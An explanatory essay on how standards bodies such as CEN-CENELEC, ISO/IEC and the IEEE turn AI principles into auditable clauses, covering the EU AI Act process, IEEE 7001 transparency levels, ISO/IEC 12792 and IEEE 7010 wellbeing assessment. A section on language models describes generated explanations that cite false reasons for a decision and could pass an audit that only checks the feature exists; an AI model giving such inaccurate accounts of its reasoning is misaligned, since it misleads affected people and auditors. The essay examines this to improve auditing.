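# How Technical Standards Bodies Turn AI Principles into Auditable Requirements

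## What standards are and what makes a clause auditable

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for common use. Standards specify the size of a sheet of paper, for example, and the impact a crash helmet must withstand. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Since the late 2010s, committees have also written standards for artificial intelligence (AI), often starting from ethical declarations that AI should be fair, safe, transparent or good for people's wellbeing. A committee has to turn these principles into clauses, the numbered provisions of a standard, and word each one so that an auditor can determine whether it has been met.

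A requirement is auditable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether it has been met. The principle "AI should be transparent" fails this test, however good the evidence is. If two auditors applied it to a program that ranks job applicants, one might pass the program because the supplier has published the source code, while the other might fail it because a rejected applicant doesn't know why she was ranked forty-third. Neither would be wrong, because the principle doesn't specify who should be able to see into the system, what they should see, how much is enough or what evidence would show it. It doesn't even specify whether "AI" means the trained model, the recruitment product around it or the company that sells the product.

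Vague wording helps principles win the assent of people who disagree about a great deal. In 2016 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards, launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. More than 700 experts contributed to the resulting reports, the *Ethically Aligned Design* series, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency, grew out of the same work. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles. Under the one on transparency, those who build and run AI systems should give meaningful information suited to the context. A government can sign a principle worded that way, but it doesn't specify who decides what is meaningful, which an auditor would want to know.

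A committee might write instead: "When an applicant asks, the system shall display the three items in the application that most lowered its score." The audience, the content and the amount are now definite, and an auditor can check them by submitting an application. But different methods for tracing a model's score back to its inputs can give different answers for the same score, so two auditors could reach different verdicts if they used different tools. The clause also needs a procedure, such as deleting each item in turn, rerunning the program and recording how far the score moves.

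### Who writes standards

People join the working groups behind the IEEE's ethics standards as individual experts and, formally at least, do not represent a country or an employer. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) instead have national bodies as members, one for each country, which nominate the experts and cast the votes. The two organisations share a subcommittee, SC 42, that writes international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation.

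CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, also have national bodies as members. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which experts apply to join through a national standards body. The committee is not large, given how many companies its texts will reach. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 195 eligible participants at the time of a survey in spring 2025. Some organisations without a national seat can also comment on drafts. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including ETUC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

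Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, the European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, prefers them to do so where the international text fits EU law. EU law recognises three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (which developed around telecommunications). Only these three, and not the IEEE, can write the standards to which the EU attaches legal effects.

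### What a clause binds, and whom

In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A company can ignore a "should" and still claim to meet the standard, so "AI should be transparent", copied into a standard word for word, would bind nobody. A committee that cannot agree on "shall" can use "should" instead. Requirements belong in the normative part of the document, and drafters may not put them in the foreword or the statement of scope. Readers who want to know what a standard requires can start by searching for "shall".

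Requirements also differ in what they apply to. For the recruitment program, a requirement on the organisation might be that the supplier shall appoint someone to answer applicants' questions. The auditor looks for a name, a job description and perhaps a budget. A requirement on a process might be that, before every release, the supplier shall try out the explanations on a sample of applicants and record the results. The auditor reads those records. The clause about displaying three items is a requirement on the product, so the auditor tests the program itself.

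A supplier could meet requirements on its organisation and processes, by appointing the contact person and keeping immaculate records, and still sell a program that nobody can understand. Product requirements have a different weakness, which matters more for software than for crash helmets. The auditor tests one version, and the supplier may replace it next month. A sound process at least has some bearing on the replacement. Committees therefore write both kinds of requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a clear example of the organisational kind, a standard on the quality management system that a provider of AI systems has to define, implement and maintain. This standard is one of many management system standards, which cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, manages risk and improves. Other documents cover the properties of its products.

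### From a law to a presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives standards an unusually large role. Its most extensive requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, including systems used in hiring. A standard gains legal effect under the Act in five steps.

1. The legislators state the aim. Article 13, for example, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. That names an audience, which is more than the bare principle does, but "enough" is still open. The gap is deliberate. Since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, EU product laws of this type have confined themselves to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards.
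2. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that need support. For the AI Act it did so in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced the request in June 2025. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedures for showing that requirements are met).
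3. JTC 21 drafts the texts. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
4. The Commission assesses each finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

A European standard written in response to such a request is a harmonised standard, but only the fifth step changes anyone's legal position. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Providers would gain no legal benefit from following them.

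Once the reference has been published, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those. The Commission told the Ombudsman that such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant", which slightly overstates the effect. According to the Commission's published guidance, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, who may still try to show that the system breaks the law. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and a provider has to read it to know which requirements the presumption covers.

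EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be adopted and then cited in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's published decision citing it applies from 14 October. The Council of the European Union records April 2025 as the original deadline for the whole set of standards.

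Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may use its own technical solution and argue that it satisfies the Act, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has to make the whole case itself. The legislators still expected most providers to have standards available. When they amended the Act in July 2026, they cited the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance had proved more burdensome than expected (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026, opening recitals).

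### The Commission's checklist

This arrangement depends on the fourth step, the assessment, because a provider that follows a poor standard would get the same presumption as one that follows a good standard. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission what criteria it would apply to the AI standards. The Commission answered that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Outside consultants apply the checklist in many other sectors, but for AI the Commission relies on its own staff. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), concludes that the standards undergo a meaningful review of substance before the Commission approves them.

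The form is ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*. The assessor marks each criterion "fulfilled", "not fulfilled" or "N/A", and must give the clause number for any failure. Drafting committees check their own text against the same criteria before it goes out for comment and again before the final vote. Many of the two dozen or so common criteria are housekeeping, such as whether references to other standards carry dates, but four directly concern how to write a clause.

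**A clause must leave no room for arbitrary choices.** Users must be able to tell which specification applies to them. If a clause says the recruitment program "shall display the reasons for a rejection or give a general description of how it works, as appropriate", any supplier will choose the cheaper option, and the auditor will have no grounds to object. The checklist does allow conditional choices if each has a clear, objective and reproducible criterion. One fix is to make the reasons compulsory whenever no person looked at the application before the rejection, because an auditor can establish from the records whether anybody did.

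Assessment methods must be "reproducible and appropriate" and must demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Reproducibility requires some care with AI because many systems give different outputs on different runs. A clause on accuracy therefore has to specify the test data, the number of runs and the pass mark before two laboratories can be expected to agree.

A repeatable test does not necessarily measure what the law is about, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a recruitment program marks an applicant down for a gap in employment, and the gap shows in both the list of jobs and the covering letter. A test that deletes one item at a time may suggest that neither matters much, because the other still reveals the gap. Every auditor would get this same result, but it would mislead applicants.

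Few ready-made tests exist. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found that concrete mappings from the AI Act's high-level requirements to verifiable assessment activities "remain limited", and began building one by breaking each legal duty into smaller operational requirements.

A standard must not reinterpret the law by modifying legal requirements or suggesting that only some of them are valid, and it should not repeat them unsuitably. A clause that excused small suppliers from explaining their systems would clearly break this rule. Harder cases arise because a committee has to be more specific than the law without changing its meaning, and any figure it puts on "transparent enough" looks rather like an interpretation. The committee can probably avoid this problem by offering one sufficient way to meet Article 13 without saying what the article means, since the checklist lists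 "technical solutions" among the things a standard may contain.

The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. An organisation could follow every clause of the standard and still fail to manage the risks that the Act covers.

The drafters in JTC 21 took time to find this balance. In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the draft AI Act standards. Their main complaints were about how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

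The checklist warns against clauses that address a company's competence or resources rather than the product's design and properties. "Qualified staff shall write the explanations" fails, but would pass if it specified what the explanations must contain. This is because a standard should state the result a product must achieve and let the supplier choose how to achieve it. For the same reason, the standard may not dictate whether the supplier, the customer or an independent body carries out the tests.

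Read literally, this last criterion would have disqualified EN 18286, which deals entirely with the provider's organisation, but the Commission cited it anyway. The most likely explanation is that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so a standard supporting that article has no product property to specify. That explanation does not apply to the standards on accuracy, logging or robustness. A committee that cannot agree on an error rate will be tempted to require competent testers instead, and the criterion exists to prevent that.

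## Transparency as levels that can be checked: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which here include software as well as robots. The IEEE began the project in December 2016, approved the text in December 2021 (hence its full name, IEEE 7001-2021) and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, chaired the working group. In July 2021 he and twelve co-authors described the draft, then numbered P7001, in a paper that gives their own views, not the IEEE's.

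*IEEE P7001* (2021), by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, starts from a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, but Winfield and colleagues found that the guidelines they examined each defined it vaguely and differently. They knew of no earlier attempt to write a transparency standard.

### Transparent to whom?

The IEEE's ethics initiative originally defined transparency as the property that makes it possible to discover how and why a system acted as it did (quoted in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*). A supplier could argue that published source code meets this definition, since a patient expert can discover a great deal from it. The P7001 draft instead defined transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the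 system's behaviour and in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder.

Nobody can judge whether information is meaningful without knowing who will receive it, so the working group divided the audience into five groups.

- Users need to predict what the system will do. Someone who lives with a care robot might want to ask it, "What would you do if I fell down?"
- The public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what it records about them.
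- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and, if the system learns, details of its training data.
- Incident investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Their model is the flight data recorder in an aircraft.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive, and may also ask how the company manages quality and whether it assessed ethical risks.

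A designer can learn little about one group's needs from another's. An investigator wants a complete log of sensor readings, which is no help to a nervous care-home resident. Winfield and colleagues therefore treat the groups as independent, so a system can do well for one and badly for another.

The groups are still broad. The standard's definition of a user covers both people who interact with a system every day and people who do so only briefly, and one of its examples treats loan applicants as users of a credit-scoring system. By that reading, a recruiter who runs a hiring program and an applicant it ranks are both users. They need different explanations, but a program could reach a level by serving only one of them. The published scope also excludes the transparency of one system to another.

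### From a property to a scale

The working group reasoned that transparency can be measured because its effects come in degrees, even though it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. After an accident, an investigator may be unable to discover anything about the cause, or may have a detailed timeline, and a committee can set thresholds between these extremes. The group chose a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable) for each audience. With more levels, neighbouring ones would have been hard to tell apart.

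Each level from 1 upwards requires the system to have a specific property. The assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has that property, and designers can choose how to provide it.

The working group set level 1 of the scale at what a good product already had or could easily add. It made the higher levels progressively harder, in some cases beyond what researchers could yet do. If the levels had described the robots of 2021, most well-designed products would have scored highly and their makers would have had little reason to improve them.

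The table below lists the levels for users. The first column of wording is the abbreviated, robots-only version from Winfield and colleagues' paper. The second paraphrases the August 2021 draft, which Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) used in *Mind The Gap*, their study of how designers understood the standard.

| Level | Users: wording in the paper | Users: draft of August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
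| 0 | None | Barely any transparency, or none |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a displayed or spoken answer | A function that briefly and immediately explains the latest activity |
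| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A function that briefly and immediately explains the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Schor and colleagues found no significant changes relevant to their work between the August draft and the published standard, so the right-hand column is a good guide to the final text. Some differences between that column and the paper may be due only to abbreviation, but level 5 is a real addition, because the paper left it empty. Level 1 no longer requires a manual. Level 4 became vaguer, since "a given situation" could mean a hypothetical situation or the user's current one.

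The definition of transparency changed as well. The drafters replaced "honest" with "truthful" and added a recommendation, worded with "should", that transparency avoid disclosures that are technically true but framed in a misleading way. Winfield and colleagues conceded in the paper that several of the higher levels needed techniques that were not ready to apply, while the later draft, as quoted by Schor and colleagues, describes every level as "technically feasible". The published standard also has a broader fifth group, which the IEEE Standards Association describes as expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation.

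For incident investigators, the paper gives these levels:

| Level | Incident investigators: wording in the paper, abbreviated |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | As level 2, in an existing open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
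| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions added |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The wording of these levels makes them cumulative from level 2 upwards, so a robot at level 4 also meets the lower ones. The user levels are not cumulative, since a designer may offer a simulation without a manual. The result for users is therefore a list of levels rather than a single score, and an average across the five groups would be meaningless.

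The investigators' levels are also easier to audit, because engineers will agree on whether a log contains timestamps but may well disagree on whether a web page is "accessible information".

### What is required and what is found

A company designing a product uses the standard to write a System Transparency Specification, which states the levels the product must reach for each group and why. Anyone examining an existing product uses it to carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which states the levels the product has reached and the evidence for them.

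Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear that talks using a chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes and can crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared for them, and that parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no log of events, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder.

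The table shows the scores and, in the last column, what the next level up would require. For three of the groups, that requirement comes from the paper's other example, a hospital cleaning robot.

| Group | Level found | Evidence | The next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks; an online visual guide for parents and children | A "why did you just do that?" function |
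| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes | Physical cues to where the sensors are; public information on what data the robot stores and why |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate; descriptions of the system and its validation | A high-level model or simulation of the robot |
| Incident investigators | 2 | A log of inputs, commands and outputs | A standard log format and a record of high-level decisions |
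| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult | Processes of ethical governance |

Without the recorder, RoboTED would presumably have scored 0 for investigators, and the gap would have been obvious from the table. Whether its other scores show gaps depends on the levels the bear ought to reach. Its score of 1 for bystanders looks low for a toy with cameras in its eyes, because a visiting child's parents would learn that it is a robot but not what it films. But an assessment records only the level a system has reached, so this score counts as a failure only if someone has specified level 2 for bystanders.

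In the cleaning robot's specification, its fictional maker, nextVac, requires levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. Suppose an assessor finds that the finished machine logs sensor inputs, commands and wheel movements in a standard format, but not high-level decisions. The machine then reaches only level 2 for investigators, and the engineers have to add a record of those decisions to reach level 3. If the robot ran into a patient before they did, investigators could see from the log that a sensor had detected something and that the wheels kept turning, but not whether the software had decided to stop and failed, or had never decided to stop.

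The company also has to explain why it does not require higher levels. It left out levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. If a later version did learn, that reason would no longer hold, and the company would need to review the specification.

RoboTED's scores are open to dispute. For the public, level 1 follows a rule that an autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The bear does so when it wakes, so a child who comes into the room ten minutes later hears no announcement, and a strict assessor could give the bear 0. The scores for lawyers are also questionable. In nextVac's specification, level 1 is a certified quality management system and level 2 is an ethical risk assessment. RoboTED's entry mentions only the risk assessment, although in most groups each level includes the ones below it. These are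 outline examples, and the full standard may settle both points, but they show that assessors can still disagree about whether a system passes a yes-or-no test.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A manufacturer could therefore comply by supplying a manual for one group and nothing for the others. Winfield and colleagues accept this for simple, harmless products, but say that claiming only "system x is compliant" would be misleading, and that a proper claim reports the result for every group. They leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment and point to a British standard, BS 8611, for the method. IEEE 7001 thus defines the levels, but a customer, a regulator or the company itself has to decide which levels a system must reach.

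### Does a feature mean that anyone understands?

A system can meet a level by having the required feature, even if nobody reads the manual or understands the explanation. The draft's definition of transparency requires a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", but the abbreviated levels do not require an assessor to ask stakeholders whether the information is meaningful to them.

The working group had practical reasons for this choice. The standard had to cover both vacuum cleaners and medical software, and each requirement had to be precise enough for an assessor to check whether the measure was present. Members sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and without knowing the purpose they had no obvious way to measure success. Some also doubted that explanations were always desirable, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can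 add errors that a plain log would not contain.

Winfield and colleagues also suggest that explanations may mislead by being persuasive. They cite a 2020 experiment in which data scientists who had tools for interpreting a model became overconfident in it. If the same happens to users, raising a product from level 2 to level 3 could make them worse at judging when to distrust it.

Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues carried out the main later evaluation of the levels, surveying 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewing 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that designing transparency for users was important, and 23 thought it difficult. Each interviewee saw one user level, from 1 to 3, and one of two scenarios from the standard: a video site that explains its moderation to creators, or a lender that explains credit scores to applicants.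 The standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for both. Four interviewees considered their level appropriate, 11 considered it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not consider it appropriate.

Their objections are more useful than the totals. One software engineer, asked whether a design had met level 1, said "Nope, can't answer that question", because the text did not say who the users were or what they needed to know. An auditor would have the same difficulty. The engineer also imagined a hostile colleague who had several true reasons for refusing a loan and displayed the most offensive one. Another interviewee said that rejected applicants would want to know what to do next, and that information that left this out would only frustrate them.

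The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. The drafters expected each level to be typically harder than the one before, but 16 of the 32 respondents thought level 2, interactive training material, was difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Level 1 was the easiest and level 5 the hardest, as expected.

This is fairly weak evidence against the standard. The participants came largely through the lead author's networks, most worked in Europe, and several found the English wording a barrier. An interviewee who saw only level 1 could reasonably call it incomplete, but the standard recommends it alongside levels 2 and 3. Schor and colleagues say they were not assessing the standard itself. Most importantly, they asked designers whether a feature seemed appropriate but did not test whether it helped users. Their results support the narrower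 criticism that the user levels are worded too loosely for many of the people who would have to implement them.

An experiment could test the effect on users directly. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI* (title shortened) shows that researchers can turn the standard into an experimental condition. In that human–robot study, the robot followed the provisions for users and bystanders by giving more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. Comparing what people understand with and without such features would address the objection. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* starts from the same idea, that people should find a robot's actions understandable and predictable.

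A committee could build this into a clause: "After using the explanation function, at least eight of ten first-time users shall correctly predict the robot's next action in the listed situations." Such a clause measures understanding, but the committee would have to specify who the test users are, how many take part and which situations they see, or two laboratories would reach different verdicts. It would also need different tests for a teddy bear and a credit-scoring program. A general standard can hardly provide those, which is probably the best defence of the working group's choice.

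### Language models and their explanations

The working group counted chatbots among the systems it covered. The large language models behind today's chatbots, which generate text in reply to almost any request, fit the user levels so well that the fit is suspicious. When a user asks, a model will generate an explanation of its last answer (level 3) or a description of what it would do in another situation (level 4). It will also adjust the explanation for a child or an engineer, which is most of level 5. Roboticists regarded these levels as research problems in 2021, but chatbots now reach them with almost no extra work from developers.

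The model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. For example, the explanation for a job applicant's low ranking might cite a lack of experience when the actual cause was the applicant's postcode. That explanation would fail the definition because it is not truthful, but an assessor who checked only that the function exists would still pass it.

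Level 4 is easier to check than level 3 if it covers hypothetical cases. To check a level 3 explanation, the assessor can delete the item cited in the explanation and rerun the program, although another item may contain the same information, as the covering letter did for the gap in employment. At level 4, the assessor can have the model predict how it would rank a hundred altered applications, then submit them and count the correct predictions. Level 4 as worded requires only that the system have this function, so a committee would have to add the requirement to count correct predictions and set a pass mark.

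Level 4 for investigators requires a log of the reasons for decisions, which would raise the same problem. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could save that as the log, but the model generates this text too, and it may leave out what mattered. A company that rents a model through a programming interface can't easily record the internal processes that this level needs, because such interfaces do not normally give access to them, as Winfield and colleagues noted in 2021.

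Other kinds of transparency depend less on the model's account of itself. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, includes the documents cited for an answer and the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which give some idea of its uncertainty. A reader can check whether a cited document supports the answer, although that does not prove that the model relied on it. Product teams also have to choose between kinds of transparency when they buy a model. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked builders to rank features that explain individual answers alongside reports that compare models' accuracy, fairness and safety. An outsider can check such a report by repeating its tests, but explanations are harder to check this way.

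Winfield and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their levels suit learning systems badly, and replied that an assessment is valuable precisely when it exposes gaps in such systems. That is right if the assessor tests whether the system's explanations are true and records any unverified explanation as unverified. If the assessor only checks that the "why" button produces an explanation, the assessment will hide the gap.

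### A list without levels: ISO/IEC 12792

ISO and the IEC approached transparency differently. Their *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) classifies the information that people might need about an AI system, so that suppliers, customers and regulators use the same terms. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21, the European committee. It defines transparency as the property that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system". Unlike the IEEE's definition, this one does not mention honesty, causes or whether the information is in a form the recipient can understand.

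The taxonomy has four parts:

- The context part covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- The system part covers matters such as intended purposes, precluded uses, limitations, logging and test results.
- The model part covers the technology, how the developer built the model, the computing power and the data used.
- The dataset part covers where the data came from, how someone prepared them and what biases they have. It stands alone because several systems may use the same dataset.

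ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, says that its users "can" consider all four parts for a given system. Neither version sets levels, so if one supplier writes a sentence under "data biases and limitations" and another writes forty pages, an auditor has no basis in the taxonomy for preferring the second. An auditor can use the taxonomy once a law, a contract or another standard specifies which items are compulsory and how much detail each needs. ISO and the IEC intended it as a basis for such standards for particular technologies, industries or regions.

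Others can also score transparency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, has a "Transparency Matrix" that compares models by the extent and quality of their providers' disclosures. A well-documented model may still give its users no idea why it produced an answer, which the matrix would not capture because it ranks only disclosure.

The objection that disclosure does not guarantee understanding therefore applies even more strongly to the taxonomy than to IEEE 7001. The rejected applicant could read about the program's purpose, training data and known biases without learning why she came forty-third. An organisation choosing between two recruitment programs would find the same documents much more useful, because it is comparing whole systems and may have specialists to read them.

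CEN and CENELEC have adopted the taxonomy unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, which gives it a route into European practice that IEEE 7001 lacks, though adoption alone brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Winfield and colleagues had also hoped for a family of more specific standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles, but IEEE lists no other active project or standard from the working group. A committee writing a transparency standard for recruitment software could take its list of disclosures from ISO/IEC 12792 and its audiences from IEEE 7001, but would have to write its own test of whether applicants understood the result.

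## Wellbeing as a set of indicators: IEEE 7010

An assessor applying IEEE 7001 can look for a feature in the product, but wellbeing is a property of people, and it depends on rent, weather and illness as well as the product. To make "AI should improve human wellbeing" auditable, a committee must decide how to measure wellbeing and how to tell which changes came from the product. IEEE 7010 gives detailed guidance on how to measure wellbeing but rather little on how to identify the causes of changes in it.

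IEEE 7010 recommends a way for organisations to assess how autonomous and intelligent systems affect people's wellbeing. The IEEE (2020) approved the document in March, published it in May and offers it free. The paper *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), written by four people who helped to develop the document, gives the fullest account of how it works.

### Twelve domains and borrowed indicators

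IEEE 7010 defines wellbeing as the "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing" of individuals, communities and populations who can meet their economic needs in a thriving natural environment. This definition is so broad that, read literally, a chatbot's effect on wellbeing includes the electricity it uses and its effect on people who have never opened it.

An auditor could do little with the definition alone, so IEEE 7010 divides wellbeing into twelve domains: affect (moods and emotions), satisfaction with life, psychological wellbeing, health, community, culture, education, economy, work, environment, human settlements and government. Each domain has sample indicators, which are things an auditor can measure or ask people about. An environmental indicator might be the level of air pollution, and one for satisfaction with life might be the answer to a survey question.

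The drafters took these indicators from existing surveys and statistics. The IEEE Global Initiative's *The State of Well-being Metrics* groups wellbeing measures into those from positive psychology, international governmental bodies, business and crowdsourced data. Musikanski (2020), who chaired the working group, describes the result in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* as a "near encyclopedic collection" of indicators.

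Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues call the use of research-validated indicators a hallmark of IEEE 7010. Validating a question means showing that people understand it in the same way and that their answers are consistent with other evidence of the same thing, which can take years. A company that wrote its own questions could word them to draw flattering answers. Existing indicators also come with figures that have already been collected. In *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development*, written while the project was under way, project leaders Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues (2019) planned to use such figures as a baseline before collecting anything new.

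Many of these indicators describe whole countries, which is a disadvantage because a product may reach only a few thousand people. IEEE 7010 therefore lets a company adapt an indicator if it records the change, but the adapted version loses some of the original's value. For example, if a company changes "How satisfied are you with your life?" to "How satisfied are you with your life since you installed the app?", it can no longer compare the answers with national figures.

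### The assessment, activity by activity

The Well-Being Impact Assessment, a cycle of five activities, is the core of the document. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, a program people talk to as they might to a friend. The company and its figures are invented.

**Internal analysis and engagement.** The company starts by answering five questions: what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), whom else it may affect, and how likely its good and bad effects are and what could be done about them. The chatbot's unintended users might include twelve-year-olds, and it might also affect users' partners. The company then interviews members of these groups or runs focus groups with them. The drafters expect this to go well beyond ordinary product testing. A maker of school software, for example, should talk to students, teachers, parents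 and administrators. In the chatbot's case, a few partners mention that the user has stopped going out to see friends.

The company uses these conversations to build a "dashboard" of indicators. For each indicator, it records the source, the reason for choosing it, its domain and any adaptation. It chooses a short loneliness questionnaire for the psychological wellbeing domain, a standard question about life satisfaction for the satisfaction with life domain, and weekly hours spent in person with friends and family for the community domain. It includes the last indicator because of what the partners said.

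**Collecting data.** The company writes a plan that states whom it will ask, how and how often. It needs a baseline from its users and from statistically similar non-users, then more measurements after the users have spent time with the product. It surveys 400 new users in January, before their first conversation with the chatbot, and again in July. It also surveys 400 non-users of similar age and loneliness in both months.

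| Indicator (invented figures) | Users, January | Users, July | Comparison group, January | Comparison group, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, from 3 to 9 (lower is better) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Hours a week in person with friends and family | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

Wellbeing data are sensitive because they can reveal, for example, who is lonely, which advertisers would want to know. Companies may also collect clicks, health readings or facial expressions for an assessment. IEEE 7010 mentions protections such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but it is not a data protection standard.

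**Analysis and improvement.** Loneliness fell by 0.6 points among users and by 0.4 points in the comparison group, so the company can attribute only 0.2 points to the chatbot. Counting the full 0.6 would overstate its effect, because people tend to look for a companion when they are loneliest, and many would have felt better by July anyway. The same comparison reduces the gain in life satisfaction from 0.4 points to 0.1. Users' time with friends and family, the third indicator, fell by 1.5 hours a week while the comparison group's rose by 0.2, a gap of 1.7 hours.

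The company should use these results to improve the product. It might have the chatbot end conversations sooner or encourage people to call a friend. IEEE 7010 leaves that decision to the company because the right change depends on the product and its circumstances.

The company then repeats the assessment with better questions and perhaps a new indicator for sleep. Repetition is particularly necessary for software because the product can change between measurements. If the developer replaced the underlying language model in April, the July figures reflect the combined effect of two rather different companions.

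### What an assessor could verify

IEEE 7010 has checklists for its activities and tasks, so an assessor could verify much of this. The assessor can check whether the company has written answers to the five questions, read the interview notes, check that each indicator has a source and a reason, see whether the company wrote its data plan before it saw any data, and recalculate the table from the survey responses. Two assessors would probably agree on all of that, but they might disagree about whether the company talked to enough people, especially if it interviewed thirty enthusiastic users and only two partners.

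None of these checks would establish that the chatbot caused the changes. The people in the comparison group resemble the users in age and loneliness, but they did not choose to install a companion chatbot. Somebody who has just moved to a new city will see old friends less often and may well install one for that reason. A few hundred such people among the users could produce the whole gap of 1.7 hours, even if the chatbot had no effect. Dropouts could also distort the figures, because if disappointed users had ignored the July survey, the remaining answers would make the results look better than they were.

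Evaluators of public policy have dealt with this attribution problem for decades, and *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) proposes adopting their methods. The most reliable way to find out what would have happened without the AI system is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the product. The chatbot company could give a random half of its new customers access in January and the rest in July. People who had just moved city would then be about equally common in both halves.

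This kind of trial has limits. Some people on the waiting list will install a rival's chatbot, and the trial leaves out the users' friends, who also lose those evenings together. Effects on a whole society are even harder to measure, because once most people have a companion chatbot, hardly anyone is left to compare them with. Havrda and Rakova suggest introducing a system in only one of two similar regions, which would show some of these effects if the company were willing to wait.

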